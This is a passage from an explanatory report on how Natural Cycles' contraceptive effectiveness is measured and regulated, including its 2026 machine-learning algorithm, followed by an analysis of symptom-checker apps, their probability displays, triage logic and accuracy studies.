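
Both measures assume that women who leave have the same risk as those who stay. If a woman stops using the app because she is pregnant and ignores the company's emails, both measures will be too low. The company tries to catch such cases by presuming a woman is pregnant if she stops logging late in her cycle while her temperature is still high. The worst-case calculation in the FDA review adds another 109 possible pregnancies, which raises the index from 6.5 to 7.9. In the 2016 study, the index rises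 from 7.0 to 9.8. The higher figures are upper limits, since most women who leave an app are probably not pregnant.

In the 2017 study, an estimated 54% of women stopped using the app within 12 months, compared with about 38% in Canada. Women who find daily measurements or condoms a nuisance are probably more likely to stop, so the data from later cycles may come from more committed users.

Self-selection affects both measures too, because the participants had chosen this method and paid for it. In the British study, the participants' average age was 30 and 83% had a university degree. Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues caution that their results don't apply to teenagers. A more typical group of women might well have more pregnancies. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because some users were not really trying to avoid pregnancy. In *Fertility and digital technology*, an interview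 study of 24 users, some said they had used the contraceptive mode to build up data before trying for a child.

### Why perfect-use rates differ

Published perfect-use failure rates for the app range from 0.5 to 2.5 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, partly because researchers have used different denominators. The correct rate is the number of pregnancies during perfect use divided by the woman-years of perfect use. Suppose a study covers 1,000 woman-years, of which 200 were perfect use, and four pregnancies occurred in those 200. The perfect-use rate is then 2 per 100 woman-years. Dividing the same four pregnancies by all 1,000 woman-years gives 0.4.

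The 2016 study made this mistake when it divided ten pregnancies from possible wrong green days by all 2,053 woman-years and called the result, 0.5, a perfect-use index. *Fertility awareness-based mobile application* (Frank-Herrmann, Stanford and Freundl, 2017), a letter to the journal, called the figure highly misleading. Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not calculate perfect use in the standard way, because only 8% of the days with entries included a record of whether the user had sex. Their 0.5 is better understood as a method-failure rate, which is how the company now uses it.

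The 2017 study, which reported a rate of 1.0, counted a cycle as perfect use if the woman had no unprotected sex on a red day. The British study, which reported 2.0, counted only cycles in which the woman had logged protected sex during the fertile window. Pregnancy is very unlikely in cycles without sex on fertile days, so excluding them should raise the rate. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the confidence intervals (0.5 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 2.8) overlap slightly. *Effectiveness of a Digital Fertility Awareness-Based App for Contraception* (Rowland, Kopp Kallner and colleagues, 2019), an earlier American analysis, reported 2.5.

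The Canadian researchers relied on a question about protection that only 16.6% of participants answered. They could confirm perfect use in 7% of cycles, or about 450 woman-years, so their perfect-use rate of 1.7 pregnancies per 100 woman-years is based on only seven or eight pregnancies. Logging was unreliable even among women who became pregnant, 26.5% of whom had recorded nothing about sex in that cycle.

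Natural Cycles' *How effective is NC° Birth Control?* divides the 7 yearly pregnancies per 100 women into 5 from unprotected sex on red days and 2 that happened despite condoms or abstinence, including 0.5 from wrong green days. Subtracting 2 from 7 isn't quite valid, because the 2 is a rate among perfect users only and the 7 is a rate among all users. If perfect use made up half of all use, it would contribute only 1 of the 7 pregnancies. The split therefore probably understates the share of pregnancies that come from imperfect use.

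### The risk over five years

If the yearly risk stayed at 6.5%, the chance of at least one pregnancy in five years would be 1 − (1 − 0.065)⁵, or a little over 28%. With the worst-case index of 7.9, it would be about 34%. Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues similarly projected from their own data that 52.8% of women would become pregnant within ten years.

The true five-year figure is probably below 28%, because the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. The most fertile and least careful couples tend to conceive early and leave the group, fertility declines with age, and some couples get better at using the method. But much of the decline comes from those early departures, which lower the group's average risk without making any individual safer. Suppose half of users have a yearly risk of 2% and the other half 11%, which averages 6.5%. After five years, about 10% of the lower-risk half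 and 44% of the higher-risk half would have become pregnant, or 27% overall, but a woman still in the higher-risk half would face the same 11% risk each year.

Few users will stay with the app for five years, because so many stop in the first year. Most users' five-year risk of pregnancy will depend more on the method they choose next than on the app.

### The critics and the company

Much of the independent criticism concerns who ran the studies and how. All five studies that NICE summarised had company funding, and none compared the app with another contraceptive. In their systematic review, *Reliability of Cycle Applications for Pregnancy Planning and Contraception*, Rabe and Ehlers (2025) judged the Natural Cycles studies low quality because of the maker's funding, conflicts of interest and inconsistent calculations. *Plausibility of Menstrual Cycle Apps Claiming to Support Conception*,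 an evaluation of several apps, found "severe limitations" in the designs and data, including too little detail on how the company detected unplanned pregnancies.

In their letter, Frank-Herrmann and colleagues also objected that the 2016 study included only women who had had access to the app for at least three months. Leaving out women who had just started could miss pregnancies that happened while they were still learning the method. But they praised the company for publishing outcomes at all, and for testing how its results would change if the women it had lost track of were pregnant. In the UK, the Faculty of Sexual and Reproductive Health and the charity FPA called for large independent trials and warned that a medical-device certificate does not guarantee that an app prevents pregnancy (FPA, *Sexual and reproductive health experts call for more independent research*).

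Eleonora Benhar Noccioli, the company's vice president of science and data, replied in The Pharmaceutical Journal to an article that had questioned whether the app was a contraceptive (*Natural Cycles does not merely claim to be a contraceptive*, 2026). She cited peer-reviewed studies, regulatory review and continued monitoring, which she said consistently matches or improves on the published rates. This is a good answer to the claim that the app has no evidence behind it, but a weaker one to critics of the studies, because the monitoring draws on the same kind of user data.

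A new company study addresses more of their objections. In its registration, reproduced in TrialX's *Validation of Effectiveness on NaturalCycles Users*, the company acknowledges that earlier studies were largely analyses of "passively logged user data". Participants must record every day whether they had protected sex, unprotected sex or none, and can edit an entry for only five days. They take a pregnancy test at the start of each cycle and another when they leave the study. A cycle counts as perfect use only if the woman logged every fertile day and followed the instructions on each. These changes should correct the perfect-use denominator and catch most of the pregnancies that earlier studies could have missed.

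Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks clinical trials, lists a target of 2,000 American women and an expected end date of December 2027. The company still sponsors the study, which has no comparison group. The study also excludes women over 35 and those whose cycles average less than 21 or more than 35 days, although irregular cycles are harder to predict. Daily reminders to log sex may make participants more careful than ordinary users.

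### The pill, condoms and other apps

The company's comparison page gives these failure rates, restated here as pregnancies per 100 women in a year:

| Method | Typical use | Perfect use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Cycles | 7 | 2 |
| Contraceptive pill | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| Condom | 13 | 2 |
| Withdrawal | 20 | 4 |

KFF's *Fertility Awareness-Based Methods to Prevent Pregnancy* (2025) also gives about 7 for typical use of the pill. But the table compares different kinds of evidence. According to a footnote in Sina Medical's *Unintended pregnancy and method continuation*, which reproduces a standard American table of failure rates, too few women use any one fertility-awareness method for the national survey to measure it. The rates for these methods come from clinical studies, so women who chose and paid for Natural Cycles are being compared with pill users from the general population. Chelsea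 Polis of the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive-health research organisation, wrote in January 2026 that the app's typical-use rate was closer to that of condoms or diaphragms than to the pill's. By either comparison, a woman who expects to follow every instruction would do better with the pill.

The comparison with condoms is even less certain. Their typical-use failure rate is 13 on the company's page, 8 in the NICE briefing and 18 in American figures. Bull and colleagues compared the 18 with the 3.5 among app users who had previously relied on condoms, and suggested that switching to the app could prevent pregnancies. But using condoms only on red days can't be safer than using them just as reliably every day, so the app's users must have differed from condom users in general, or used condoms more reliably because they needed them less often. Women switching from an intrauterine device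 face a clear increase in risk. Former users of copper devices had an index of 5.4 with the app, compared with 0.8 for the device.

Many other apps predict fertile days without any published evidence that they prevent pregnancy. *Factors Used by Mobile Applications to Predict Female Fertility Status*, a review of five apps, found no effectiveness data for Ovia Fertility. The Dot app had a typical-use failure rate of 3.5% over six cycles, which is less than half a year. A study of the Daysy thermometer and its app reported a typical-use index of 1.3, but Rabe and Ehlers note that the journal retracted it. Only 13% of the women invited had responded, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than 13 cycles, which could have excluded women who became pregnant.

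Brondolin and colleagues estimated the pregnancy risk of relying on ordinary period trackers. Calendar-based tracking labelled at least one fertile day safe in 67% of cycles, and temperature-supported tracking did so in 41%. The predicted pregnancy risks were 22% and 9%, compared with 0.5% for the regulated contraceptive. Benhar Noccioli's letter cites the difference between 22% and 0.5% as a risk "up to 44 times higher". That ratio covers only the risk from fertile days wrongly labelled safe. It leaves out sex on days that an app correctly marks as fertile, which causes most pregnancies among Natural Cycles users, so the difference in typical use is probably much smaller.

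## Natural Cycles: clearance, advertising and the 2026 algorithm

Natural Cycles has been a certified contraceptive in Europe since February 2017 and a legal one in the United States since August 2018. Regulators in both places accepted a failure rate of about 7 pregnancies per 100 women a year, but two European bodies objected to how the company described that risk.

### Certification in Europe and the Stockholm reports

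In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies check the evidence for most medical devices, and a device that passes can carry the CE mark. The New Daily's *There is now an app for … contraception?* (2017) reports that Tüv Süd certified Natural Cycles as a class IIb device. Condoms are in the same risk category, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Misleading’ ad for contraceptive app banned by advertising watchdog*. The Swedish Medical Products Agency's *The assessment of Natural Cycles is completed* confirms that a German notified body reviewed the app. The agency supervises devices once they are on sale but does not approve them.

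In January 2018 the Stockholm hospital Södersjukhuset reported the app to the agency. Over four months, 37 women who had abortions there had been using Natural Cycles, according to The Local's *Swedish contraception app reported after dozens fall pregnant* (2018). South China Morning Post's *Algorithm method* reports that 668 women had sought abortions in total, so the 37 made up 5.5%.

Neither figure shows how well the app works, because both leave out the users who did not become pregnant. The company replied that more users naturally meant more unwanted pregnancies, which is true but would also be true if the app worked very badly.

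To get a rate, the agency had the company report its Swedish pregnancies every month from January to June 2018. There were 676, between 101 and 121 a month, and the Pearl Index stayed between 6.6 and 6.9, compared with 6.9 in the certification documents. If each index covers a single month, the figures imply roughly 20,000 active users and about 110 expected pregnancies a month. With that many pregnancies, 37 abortions in four months at one hospital are not surprising.

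The agency closed its investigation in September 2018, after the company clarified the risk of pregnancy in the instructions and the app at the agency's request. In effect, the agency checked calibration only loosely, by comparing the promised average pregnancy rate with the actual one. It relied on the company's own counts and did not ask whether 7 in 100 was low enough.

A photo caption in Medical Xpress' *Swedish regulator ends investigation of birth control app* (2018) wrongly says that about 7% of users became pregnant in the first half of the year. The 6.9% figure is a yearly rate, so the half-year figure would be about 3.5%.

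### The "highly accurate" advertisement

In July 2017 a Facebook advertisement described Natural Cycles as "a highly accurate, certified, contraceptive app". Three people complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising. The company defended the claim by citing effectiveness rates of 93% for typical use and 99% for perfect use.

The UK Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against Natural Cycles' "highly accurate" claim in August 2018. It reasoned that consumers would take the phrase to mean very reliable at preventing pregnancy, which should be judged by typical use. In typical use, the app was comparable to barrier methods such as condoms but much less effective than implants or intrauterine devices. Only 9.6% of cycles in the company's largest study counted as perfect use, so the 99% effectiveness figure for perfect use described few women's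 experience.

The 9.6% figure probably understates perfect use, since users recorded whether they had sex in only 32% of cycles. But the ruling doesn't depend on that figure. A woman reading an advertisement can't know whether she will follow the instructions perfectly for a year, and the word "accurate" can lead her to confuse the quality of the algorithm with her own chance of avoiding pregnancy.

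The advertisement also called the app a "clinically tested alternative to birth control methods". The ASA thought this phrase was unlikely to mislead by itself, but was misleading alongside "highly accurate". It told the company not to state or imply that the app was highly accurate.

### The US decision and its special controls

In August 2017 the FDA found that Natural Cycles was not substantially equivalent to any suitable device already on sale, which left the app in Class III. The company then made a De Novo request, which the FDA granted on 10 August 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Software Application for Contraception* (2019) added the decision to federal regulations as 21 CFR 884.5370. The rule creates a new type of Class II device and lists one risk specific to it, unintended pregnancy.

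The FDA's figures for the app are inconsistent. Its press announcement (FDA, 2018) gives a perfect-use failure rate of 1.8%, while its decision summary gives 1 per 100 woman-years for a study of the same size. The announcement also says that the women used the app for an average of eight months, but that was the length of the study. The 15,570 women contributed 7,353 woman-years, an average of less than six months each.

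The special controls require every app of this type to demonstrate contraceptive effectiveness in the intended population through clinical testing, but they set no minimum. According to the FDA's review on Innolitics, the women in the pregnancy study came from 37 countries, none of them the United States. The company argued that the results would apply to American users because their cycles and temperatures were similar, and because women using the app in English had a Pearl Index of 5.8. The argument from cycles was weak, since most pregnancies result from what couples do on red days and similar cycles don't imply similar condom use. A later American study found an index of 6.2, so the company's conclusion seems to have been right. A pregnancy rate reflects both errors in the app's estimates and lapses in users' behaviour, but only as an average over all users.

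The company must also show that women can tell whether the app is meant for them, and can use it correctly after reading only the directions. This control addresses how women read the display and what they do next. The evidence came from existing users, 98.9% of whom were aged 18 to 45. Age is easier to judge than the label's other cautions, which concern women with irregular cycles and women for whom pregnancy would be dangerous. The review gives no figures on whether these women recognised that the cautions applied to them. The FDA was also reassured that women in the contraceptive mode became pregnant much less often than women trying for a child, but that difference would appear even if a sizeable minority misread the colours. The review does not report that women were asked how likely they thought pregnancy was on a green day.

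Under the software requirements, which concern the estimate, the company must test the code, analyse its hazards and manage cybersecurity risks. It must also describe the algorithm and the alerts for entries outside the expected range, such as an implausible temperature.

The remaining controls cover labelling, and so how women understand the risk. The label must include these warnings:

- No contraceptive method is 100% effective.
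- The user must use another form of contraception, or abstain, on the days the app specifies.
- Certain factors may affect the accuracy of the information.
- The app cannot protect against sexually transmitted infections.

The label must also explain how to interpret the app's outputs, summarise the effectiveness study, and compare the app with other contraceptives. The comparison is probably the most useful part for a woman choosing a method. The statement "No method is 100% effective" applies to both implants and withdrawal, so it is little help in choosing between them. She may read all this in the manual or in a pop-up when she starts using the app, but its ordinary daily display is a colour.

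None of the controls addresses the uncertainty that the display leaves out. The rule does not require the app to show a probability, and it does not set how likely fertility must be for a day to be marked red. The general duty to report adverse events applies, but the rule does not require the company to keep measuring pregnancy rates after the app goes on sale. The Swedish agency required this for six months.

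### The July 2026 algorithm

The FDA has since cleared several changes without a new pregnancy study. In 2023, it accepted the Apple Watch as a source of temperatures, relying on a comparison with oral thermometers in 272 users and on the usability testing from 2018. A March 2025 clearance, listed in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, allowed doctors to prescribe the app, again with no new study, according to Innolitics.

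The July 2026 clearance, K253694, changed the algorithm itself, which now has three components (FDA, 2026). The old statistical algorithm still processes every entry first. A machine-learning model then uses the woman's data and the old algorithm's results to estimate the probabilities of ovulation and menstruation. Finally, a "Decision Engine" chooses which output to use for that woman and that cycle. The app could in principle turn these probabilities into a percentage for each day, but users avoiding pregnancy still see only red or green.

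The company developed the model on data from over 900,000 users. It randomly assigned 70% of these users to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to the final test. The ovulation dates used to train the model came from the old algorithm, which could use both temperatures and LH tests to estimate them. If some of those dates were wrong, the new model may have learned the same mistakes.

The researchers tested both algorithms against an independent standard. In 102,107 cycles from 34,935 women, they placed ovulation two days after the LH surge and worked out the six-day fertile window from that date. The algorithms used only temperatures and period dates, not the LH results. This is a clear improvement on the earlier company study, which took the "true" ovulation date from the company's own algorithm. The two-day figure is still an approximation, since the time between the surge and ovulation varies.

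The new algorithm marked 99.42% of the fertile days red, compared with 99.26% for the old one. With six fertile days in a cycle, the new figure means

6 × (1 − 0.9942) ≈ 0.035 wrong green days per cycle

or one in about 29 cycles, which is a little over two years. The old algorithm made such an error about once in 23 cycles. The two percentages look almost identical, but the number of wrong green days fell by more than a fifth.

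The 99.42% figure is a sensitivity, the share of fertile days that the app identifies as fertile, but a user might easily read it as the chance that a green day is safe. On a green morning, she needs to know the chance that the day is fertile. A 30-day cycle has about 14.5 green days, of which 0.035 are fertile, so the average chance is roughly one in 400. It is probably higher just before the red days begin than late in the cycle.

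### How much worse the new version could have been

The FDA required only that the new algorithm be non-inferior to the old one, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

| Measure | Margin, in percentage points | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of days marked green | 3.5 | 48.03% | 48.41% |
| Fertile days marked red | 0.2 | 99.26% | 99.42% |
| Cycles with ovulation detected | 1.0 | 97.59% | 98.23% |
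| Cycles with ovulation detected and dated to within two days | 1.0 | 88.12% | 88.85% |

The margin for green days allows about one fewer green day per cycle. The margin for fertile days allows 6 × 0.002 = 0.012 more wrong green days per cycle, which the FDA's summary describes as up to one extra in more than six years. The old algorithm missed only 0.74% of fertile days, so a version at the limit of this margin would have missed 0.94%, over a quarter more.

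Small losses could also build up if each version only had to come close to the one before it. That did not happen here, because the new algorithm scored higher on all four measures.

The measures assess only the final colours and dates, not whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. A consistently overconfident model could therefore pass as long as the colours were right. If the company wanted to tell a woman that her chance of being fertile today was 2%, it would need to compare such predictions with how often women were actually fertile.

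### The missing conception cycles

Before the test, the researchers removed cycles in which women conceived, because a cycle that ends in pregnancy has no next period to mark its end. But these are also the cycles in which a day wrongly marked green did the most harm.

Excluding pregnancies probably has little effect on the 99.42%. In the 2018 study, wrong green days led to 0.6 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, or about one in 2,200 cycles. At that rate, around 47 such cycles would be missing from the 102,107, compared with the roughly 3,500 wrong green days the test counted. The exclusion matters more because it means a contraceptive was tested on data with no pregnancies.

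Other filters may matter too. The researchers dropped cycles with very few temperatures, and only about a tenth of the remaining cycles had usable LH tests. Women who test their hormones are probably more careful than average. In the full test sample, 88% of users had regular cycles, and the app could do worse for women whose cycles are hard to predict. The summary gives no separate results for them.

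### What the company can change without asking

The new model is "locked", meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The app can still adapt to a woman as she adds data, because her earlier cycles are part of the input. Locking ensures that users get the model the company tested, but it also means the model cannot adjust if the mix of users changes, for instance if more women with irregular cycles join.

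The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, an agreement on changes that the company may make later without a new 510(k) filing. The plan lets Natural Cycles add wearable devices as sources of temperature data. To test a device, the company can either give it to volunteers or collect data from users who already wear it. If the results meet the agreed criteria, the company can release the update through the app stores and revise the manual. The plan does not cover retraining the model or changing what the app is for. Any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new filing.

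*Natural Cycles NC Band 2 takes on the Fitbit Air* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced a wristband for the American market that measures temperature overnight. The plan was written for this kind of device.

The 2026 summary omits the criteria that a new wearable must meet, but in July 2024 the FDA published the criteria for an earlier version of the plan. The lower end of the confidence interval for the share of fertile days marked red had to be at least 96.5%, and the device could add at most two red days per cycle compared with an oral thermometer. A true rate of 96.5% would mean 0.21 wrong green days per cycle, or about one every five cycles, which is six times the rate in the 2026 test.

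A device that passed would probably do better than that, because the whole confidence interval has to be above the threshold. The Apple Watch study had 153 cycles with a positive LH test. To pass in a study of that size, the observed share would have to be about 97.5% if each fertile day is treated as independent, which still allows 0.15 wrong green days per cycle. A woman who switches to a new wearable therefore can't assume that the 99.42% applies to her, and the published criteria don't require anyone to tell her the figure for her device.

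### Would the pregnancy rate stay the same?

There are fairly strong reasons to think it would. The new algorithm can affect pregnancies mainly through wrong green days, which became rarer, or through the number of red days, which hardly changed. The colours and instructions are the same, so there is little reason to expect couples to behave differently. More than nine in ten pregnancies in the 2018 study had causes other than a wrong green day, and a modest change to the algorithm would not affect most of those.

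A direct test would also need to be very large. If method failures fell in proportion to wrong green days, from 0.6 to about 0.47 per 100 woman-years, researchers would need roughly 50,000 woman-years on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company's current trial of 2,000 women is far too small. Requiring such a study for every update would probably stop the company from improving the algorithm.

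On the other hand, the test gives all six fertile days equal weight, although sex shortly before ovulation is much more likely to lead to pregnancy than sex five days earlier. An algorithm could therefore make fewer errors overall but more on the riskiest days. The new algorithm dates ovulation better, which makes this unlikely, but the summary does not break the errors down by day. The new algorithm still either failed to detect ovulation or misdated it by more than two days in 11% of cycles.

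The comparison also doesn't measure who uses the app. The pregnancy rate depends heavily on couples' habits, and those could change as doctors prescribe the app and wearables make it easier to use. So the 2026 test is good evidence that the new algorithm did not make the app less safe for women like those in the test, but it doesn't show that today's users have the pregnancy rate measured in 2018.

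### Period trackers that disclaim contraception

Many period trackers also predict fertile days but have not gone through this process. Taylor (2021) writes in the law review note *Fertile Ground* that the FDA treats apps offering fertility information as low-risk and does not require approval, even if some women use them as contraception. Some apps advertise "natural family planning", while others warn against contraceptive use only in the fine print. Flo Health (2026), which makes one of these trackers, says more than 500 million people use its app. In November 2026 it announced that it had met ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality, but meeting this standard does not show how often the app predicts fertile days correctly.

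A disclaimer may not change what women do. Taylor cites a survey of 1,000 women who had downloaded a fertility app to avoid pregnancy. About a quarter were "very confident" that it would work, and 46.3% were somewhat confident.

Taylor argues that Flo, Ovia and Dot already meet the definition in 21 CFR 884.5370 because they use personal data to separate fertile from non-fertile days. The argument is strongest for Dot, whose users were told that research showed it was "accurate and effective" and that "All you need is Dot the app!" It is weaker for a tracker that shows fertile days without suggesting what to do about them, because the definition also requires that the device provide its information "for preventing a pregnancy" and make recommendations about contraception. Many women only want to know when their next period is due, or are trying to conceive.

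An app's risk class depends on what its maker claims it does. The German app Ovy began as a cycle tracker in Europe's lowest risk class, Femtech Insider reports. On 14 April 2025, the company announced that the app had become a class IIb device, approved for contraception (Ovy, 2025). A company that claims its app works as contraception has to produce evidence for that claim.

In the United States, a company that says its app is not a contraceptive avoids the special controls, including the duty to publish an effectiveness study. Its users may then get less accurate predictions and know less about how accurate they are. Brondolin and colleagues found that calendar-based tracking labels fertile days as safe far more often than the regulated contraceptive does.

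Taylor would go further and move contraceptive apps into Class III, alongside intrauterine devices. That would give the FDA more control over apps that openly claim to prevent pregnancy, but it would also give other companies a stronger reason to say their apps are not contraceptives. A narrower rule might help more women by requiring any app that shows fertile days to state, next to those days, how often it labels a fertile day safe.

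## Symptom checkers: ranked causes and advice on urgency

A dedicated symptom checker asks structured questions about a user's symptoms, then lists possible causes and advises how soon to seek care. Unlike a contraceptive app, it often shows a likelihood for each cause. It usually shows no likelihood for its advice on urgency, although a mistake in that advice can do more harm than a mistake in the list.

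### From symptoms to a ranked list

Some checkers follow fixed rules, such as the triage guidelines that nurses use. Others use a probabilistic network, which links each disease to its symptoms and risk factors. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the network behind a checker from the British company Babylon Health. Doctors drew the links and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom, while the base rates came from epidemiological data where available. As the user answers, the software recalculates the probability of each disease and picks the question that would help most to confirm or rule out a disease.

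Suppose a woman reports a pain in one side, and the network contains only three causes. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

| Cause | Of 1,000 women with this pain | Also have a fever | Also have burning urination | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 800 | 16 (2%) | 0.8 (5%) | 3% |
| Kidney stone | 150 | 15 (10%) | 3 (20%) | 11% |
| Kidney infection | 50 | 40 (80%) | 24 (60%) | 86% |

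Before any questions, infection is the least likely cause, at 5%. If she has a fever, she belongs to a group of 71 women, 40 of whom have an infection (56%). If urinating also burns, the group shrinks to about 28, of whom 24 have one. In general form:

P(cause | both symptoms) = base rate × P(symptom 1 | cause) × P(symptom 2 | cause) / (sum of the same product over all causes)

This simple version assumes that, among women with the same cause, having one symptom doesn't make the other more likely. If fever and burning tend to occur together in these women, the calculation partly counts the same evidence twice and the result is too extreme. The calculation also gives no probability to causes outside the network, such as appendicitis in this example.

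The ranking is less sensitive than the percentages to how common each condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 women had an infection and 840 had a strain, infection would still rank first, but its probability would be 56% instead of 86%.

Ada Health, a Berlin company with a widely studied checker, also uses probabilistic reasoning on a knowledge base that medical experts maintain. According to its *Terms and Conditions*, a large language model now refines the suggested conditions, so the final list no longer depends only on the probabilistic calculation.

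### From causes to urgency

The urgency of a case depends on more than its most likely cause. For each possible action, Babylon's system multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm that the action would do to someone with that disease. It added the results and chose the action with the lowest expected harm, with a penalty for over-triage.

Suppose a man with chest pain has a 3% chance of a heart attack and a 97% chance of indigestion. If staying home with a heart attack counts as 100 units of harm and a needless hospital visit counts as 1, the expected harm is 3 units if he stays home and 0.97 if he goes to hospital. The symptom checker should send him to hospital, even though indigestion ranks first on its list of causes.

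Babylon also added "red-flag" rules, which set the advice for certain combinations of symptoms regardless of the calculated probabilities. Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use* describe a similar safeguard. If a user reports suicidal thoughts or chest pain that suggests a heart attack, the app stops the questions and advises her to seek care immediately, though she can choose to continue.

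A checker can be wrong about the diagnosis but right about the triage, for instance if it mistakes a kidney infection for a stone but still sends the woman to a doctor. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026) summarises earlier studies and reports that triage accuracy is usually higher than diagnostic accuracy. One likely reason is that there are far fewer levels of urgency than diseases.

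### What "8 in 10" counts

Symptom checkers display likelihood in different ways. The Dutch site Medicinfo used a bar chart. *Evaluation of Internet-Based Technology for Supporting Self-Care* (Nijland, van Gemert-Pijnen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example for headache, with a 96% chance of migraine, 1.1% of a brain tumour and 0.1% of meningitis. Ada uses counts of people. According to a user's review on its App Store page, the app reported that eight out of ten people with similar symptoms had a common cold. Symptomate offers a list of "the most probable conditions". If a list shows only the order of causes, users can't tell whether the first has a probability of 90% or 15%.

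The 96% is a share of the people who would give the same answers to the questions, but the bar chart doesn't show this. Ada's wording names the group, which avoids much of the confusion that Gigerenzer and colleagues found with rain forecasts. But "eight out of ten people" sounds as if someone had counted them, whereas in a network like Babylon's the figure comes from published base rates and doctors' estimates. It is also unclear which population the people belong to, and so which base rates apply.

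A list may also leave out likely causes. Babylon's system showed a condition only if a combination of its probability and severity passed a threshold, so a dangerous but unlikely disease could appear while a more likely, harmless one did not.

There is little research on how users read these displays. Nijland and colleagues watched 14 patients use Dutch self-care sites for imaginary complaints. The patients could not tell whether a 0.1% chance of meningitis was negligible or a real cause for concern, and some results frightened them. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 German interviews in which participants found Ada's "x out of 10" format helpful. One read that 4 out of 100 people with such symptoms had a broken ankle and replied, "Oh wow. Well then, I'll go with the most likely." Choosing the most likely cause is a sensible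 way to guess, but a 4% chance of a fracture may still be worth an X-ray. Neither study tested whether users knew which group of people the numbers described.

Explanations may help if they address what the user already fears. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) tested four types of explanation and found they had little effect on trust when people already knew about the disease. It recommends that checkers explain why they have ruled out other diseases the user may have in mind.

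### The accuracy record

Hannah Semigran and colleagues published the first systematic audit of symptom checkers in 2015, in the BMJ. They tested 23 checkers on 45 vignettes, of which 15 were emergencies, 15 needed a non-emergency appointment and 15 needed only self-care. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and gave appropriate triage advice in 57%. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a 2026 framework for reporting such studies, notes that most later researchers copied the audit's method of having someone enter written cases, many from textbooks, and comparing the output with an answer physicians had agreed on.

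A five-year follow-up, *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, used 45 vignettes to test 22 checkers. Five of the checkers could not recommend self-care. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 systematic review, found only ten eligible studies, the largest with 214 patients or vignettes.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) is the broadest review of triage. Across 19 studies, the accuracy of individual checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, while the average for laypeople without help ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. The review's averages by urgency level also allow a rough split between under-triage and over-triage, because mistakes on emergencies, the highest level, can only be under-triage, and mistakes on self-care cases, the lowest, can only be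 over-triage.

| | Checkers | Laypeople alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| Self-care cases over-triaged | 57.9% | 64.4% |

The checkers look slightly better on both measures, but the two columns come from different studies with different cases. One checker, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another, so a user can't learn much about her own checker from one such figure.

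Kopka and colleagues judged that 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area. The most common problem was the choice of cases, since textbook vignettes are clearer than the symptoms people have at home. A newer study, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025), tested one checker on harder vignettes, based on real cases that had been reported to the authorities for incorrect triage. The checker's advice was accurate in 91% of cases and safe in 94%. This result is encouraging but applies to one product and a selected set of cases.

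Studies of real patients often take place in hospitals. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) compared an app with professional triage in 2,274 people who had walked into an emergency department. They had all already decided that they needed care, the decision a checker is supposed to help people make.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that a valid study would recruit people before they fall ill, record every episode of symptoms, and have a panel of clinicians judge afterwards what care each one needed. To estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points, researchers would need 310 life-threatening episodes, which means recording 62,000 episodes in total if, as they assume, 0.5% are life-threatening. The two studies that recruited from the general population each checked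 the outcomes of fewer than 200 people. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues also see no sign that checkers have become more accurate over the past decade.

### Laypeople with and without a checker

The user makes the final decision. In a randomised trial by the group that ran the German interviews, 600 laypeople each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written of their own symptoms. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw the results screen from either Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again.

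With Ada, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, while with ChatGPT it hardly changed. Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that needed only self-care, where the share rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. In emergencies it rose from 63.6% to 81.8%, but this change was not statistically significant, and judging by the percentages, only about 22 people in the Ada group saw an emergency.

Participants often did not follow the app's advice. Of those who were right at first and then saw wrong advice from Ada, 72% kept their answer. Of those who were wrong and saw correct advice, only 37% changed to the right answer. A more accurate checker would therefore improve decisions by less than its accuracy suggests. The effect could differ in real use because the researchers entered the symptoms and the participants were not ill.

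### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A company can reduce missed emergencies by having its checker send people to hospital at a lower estimated probability of an emergency, but more people will then go needlessly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency. With a low threshold, the checker sends 19 of them to hospital, along with 490 of the other 980 users. With a higher threshold, it sends 15 of the 20 and 98 of the others.

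| | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 19 | 15 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 5 |
| Needless hospital visits | 490 | 98 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 3.7% | 13.3% |

The cautious threshold catches four more emergencies but leads to 392 more needless visits, or 98 for each additional emergency caught. It is the better choice only if missing an emergency is at least 98 times as bad as a needless visit. With the 0.5% emergency rate that Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume, the ratio would be 398 to one.

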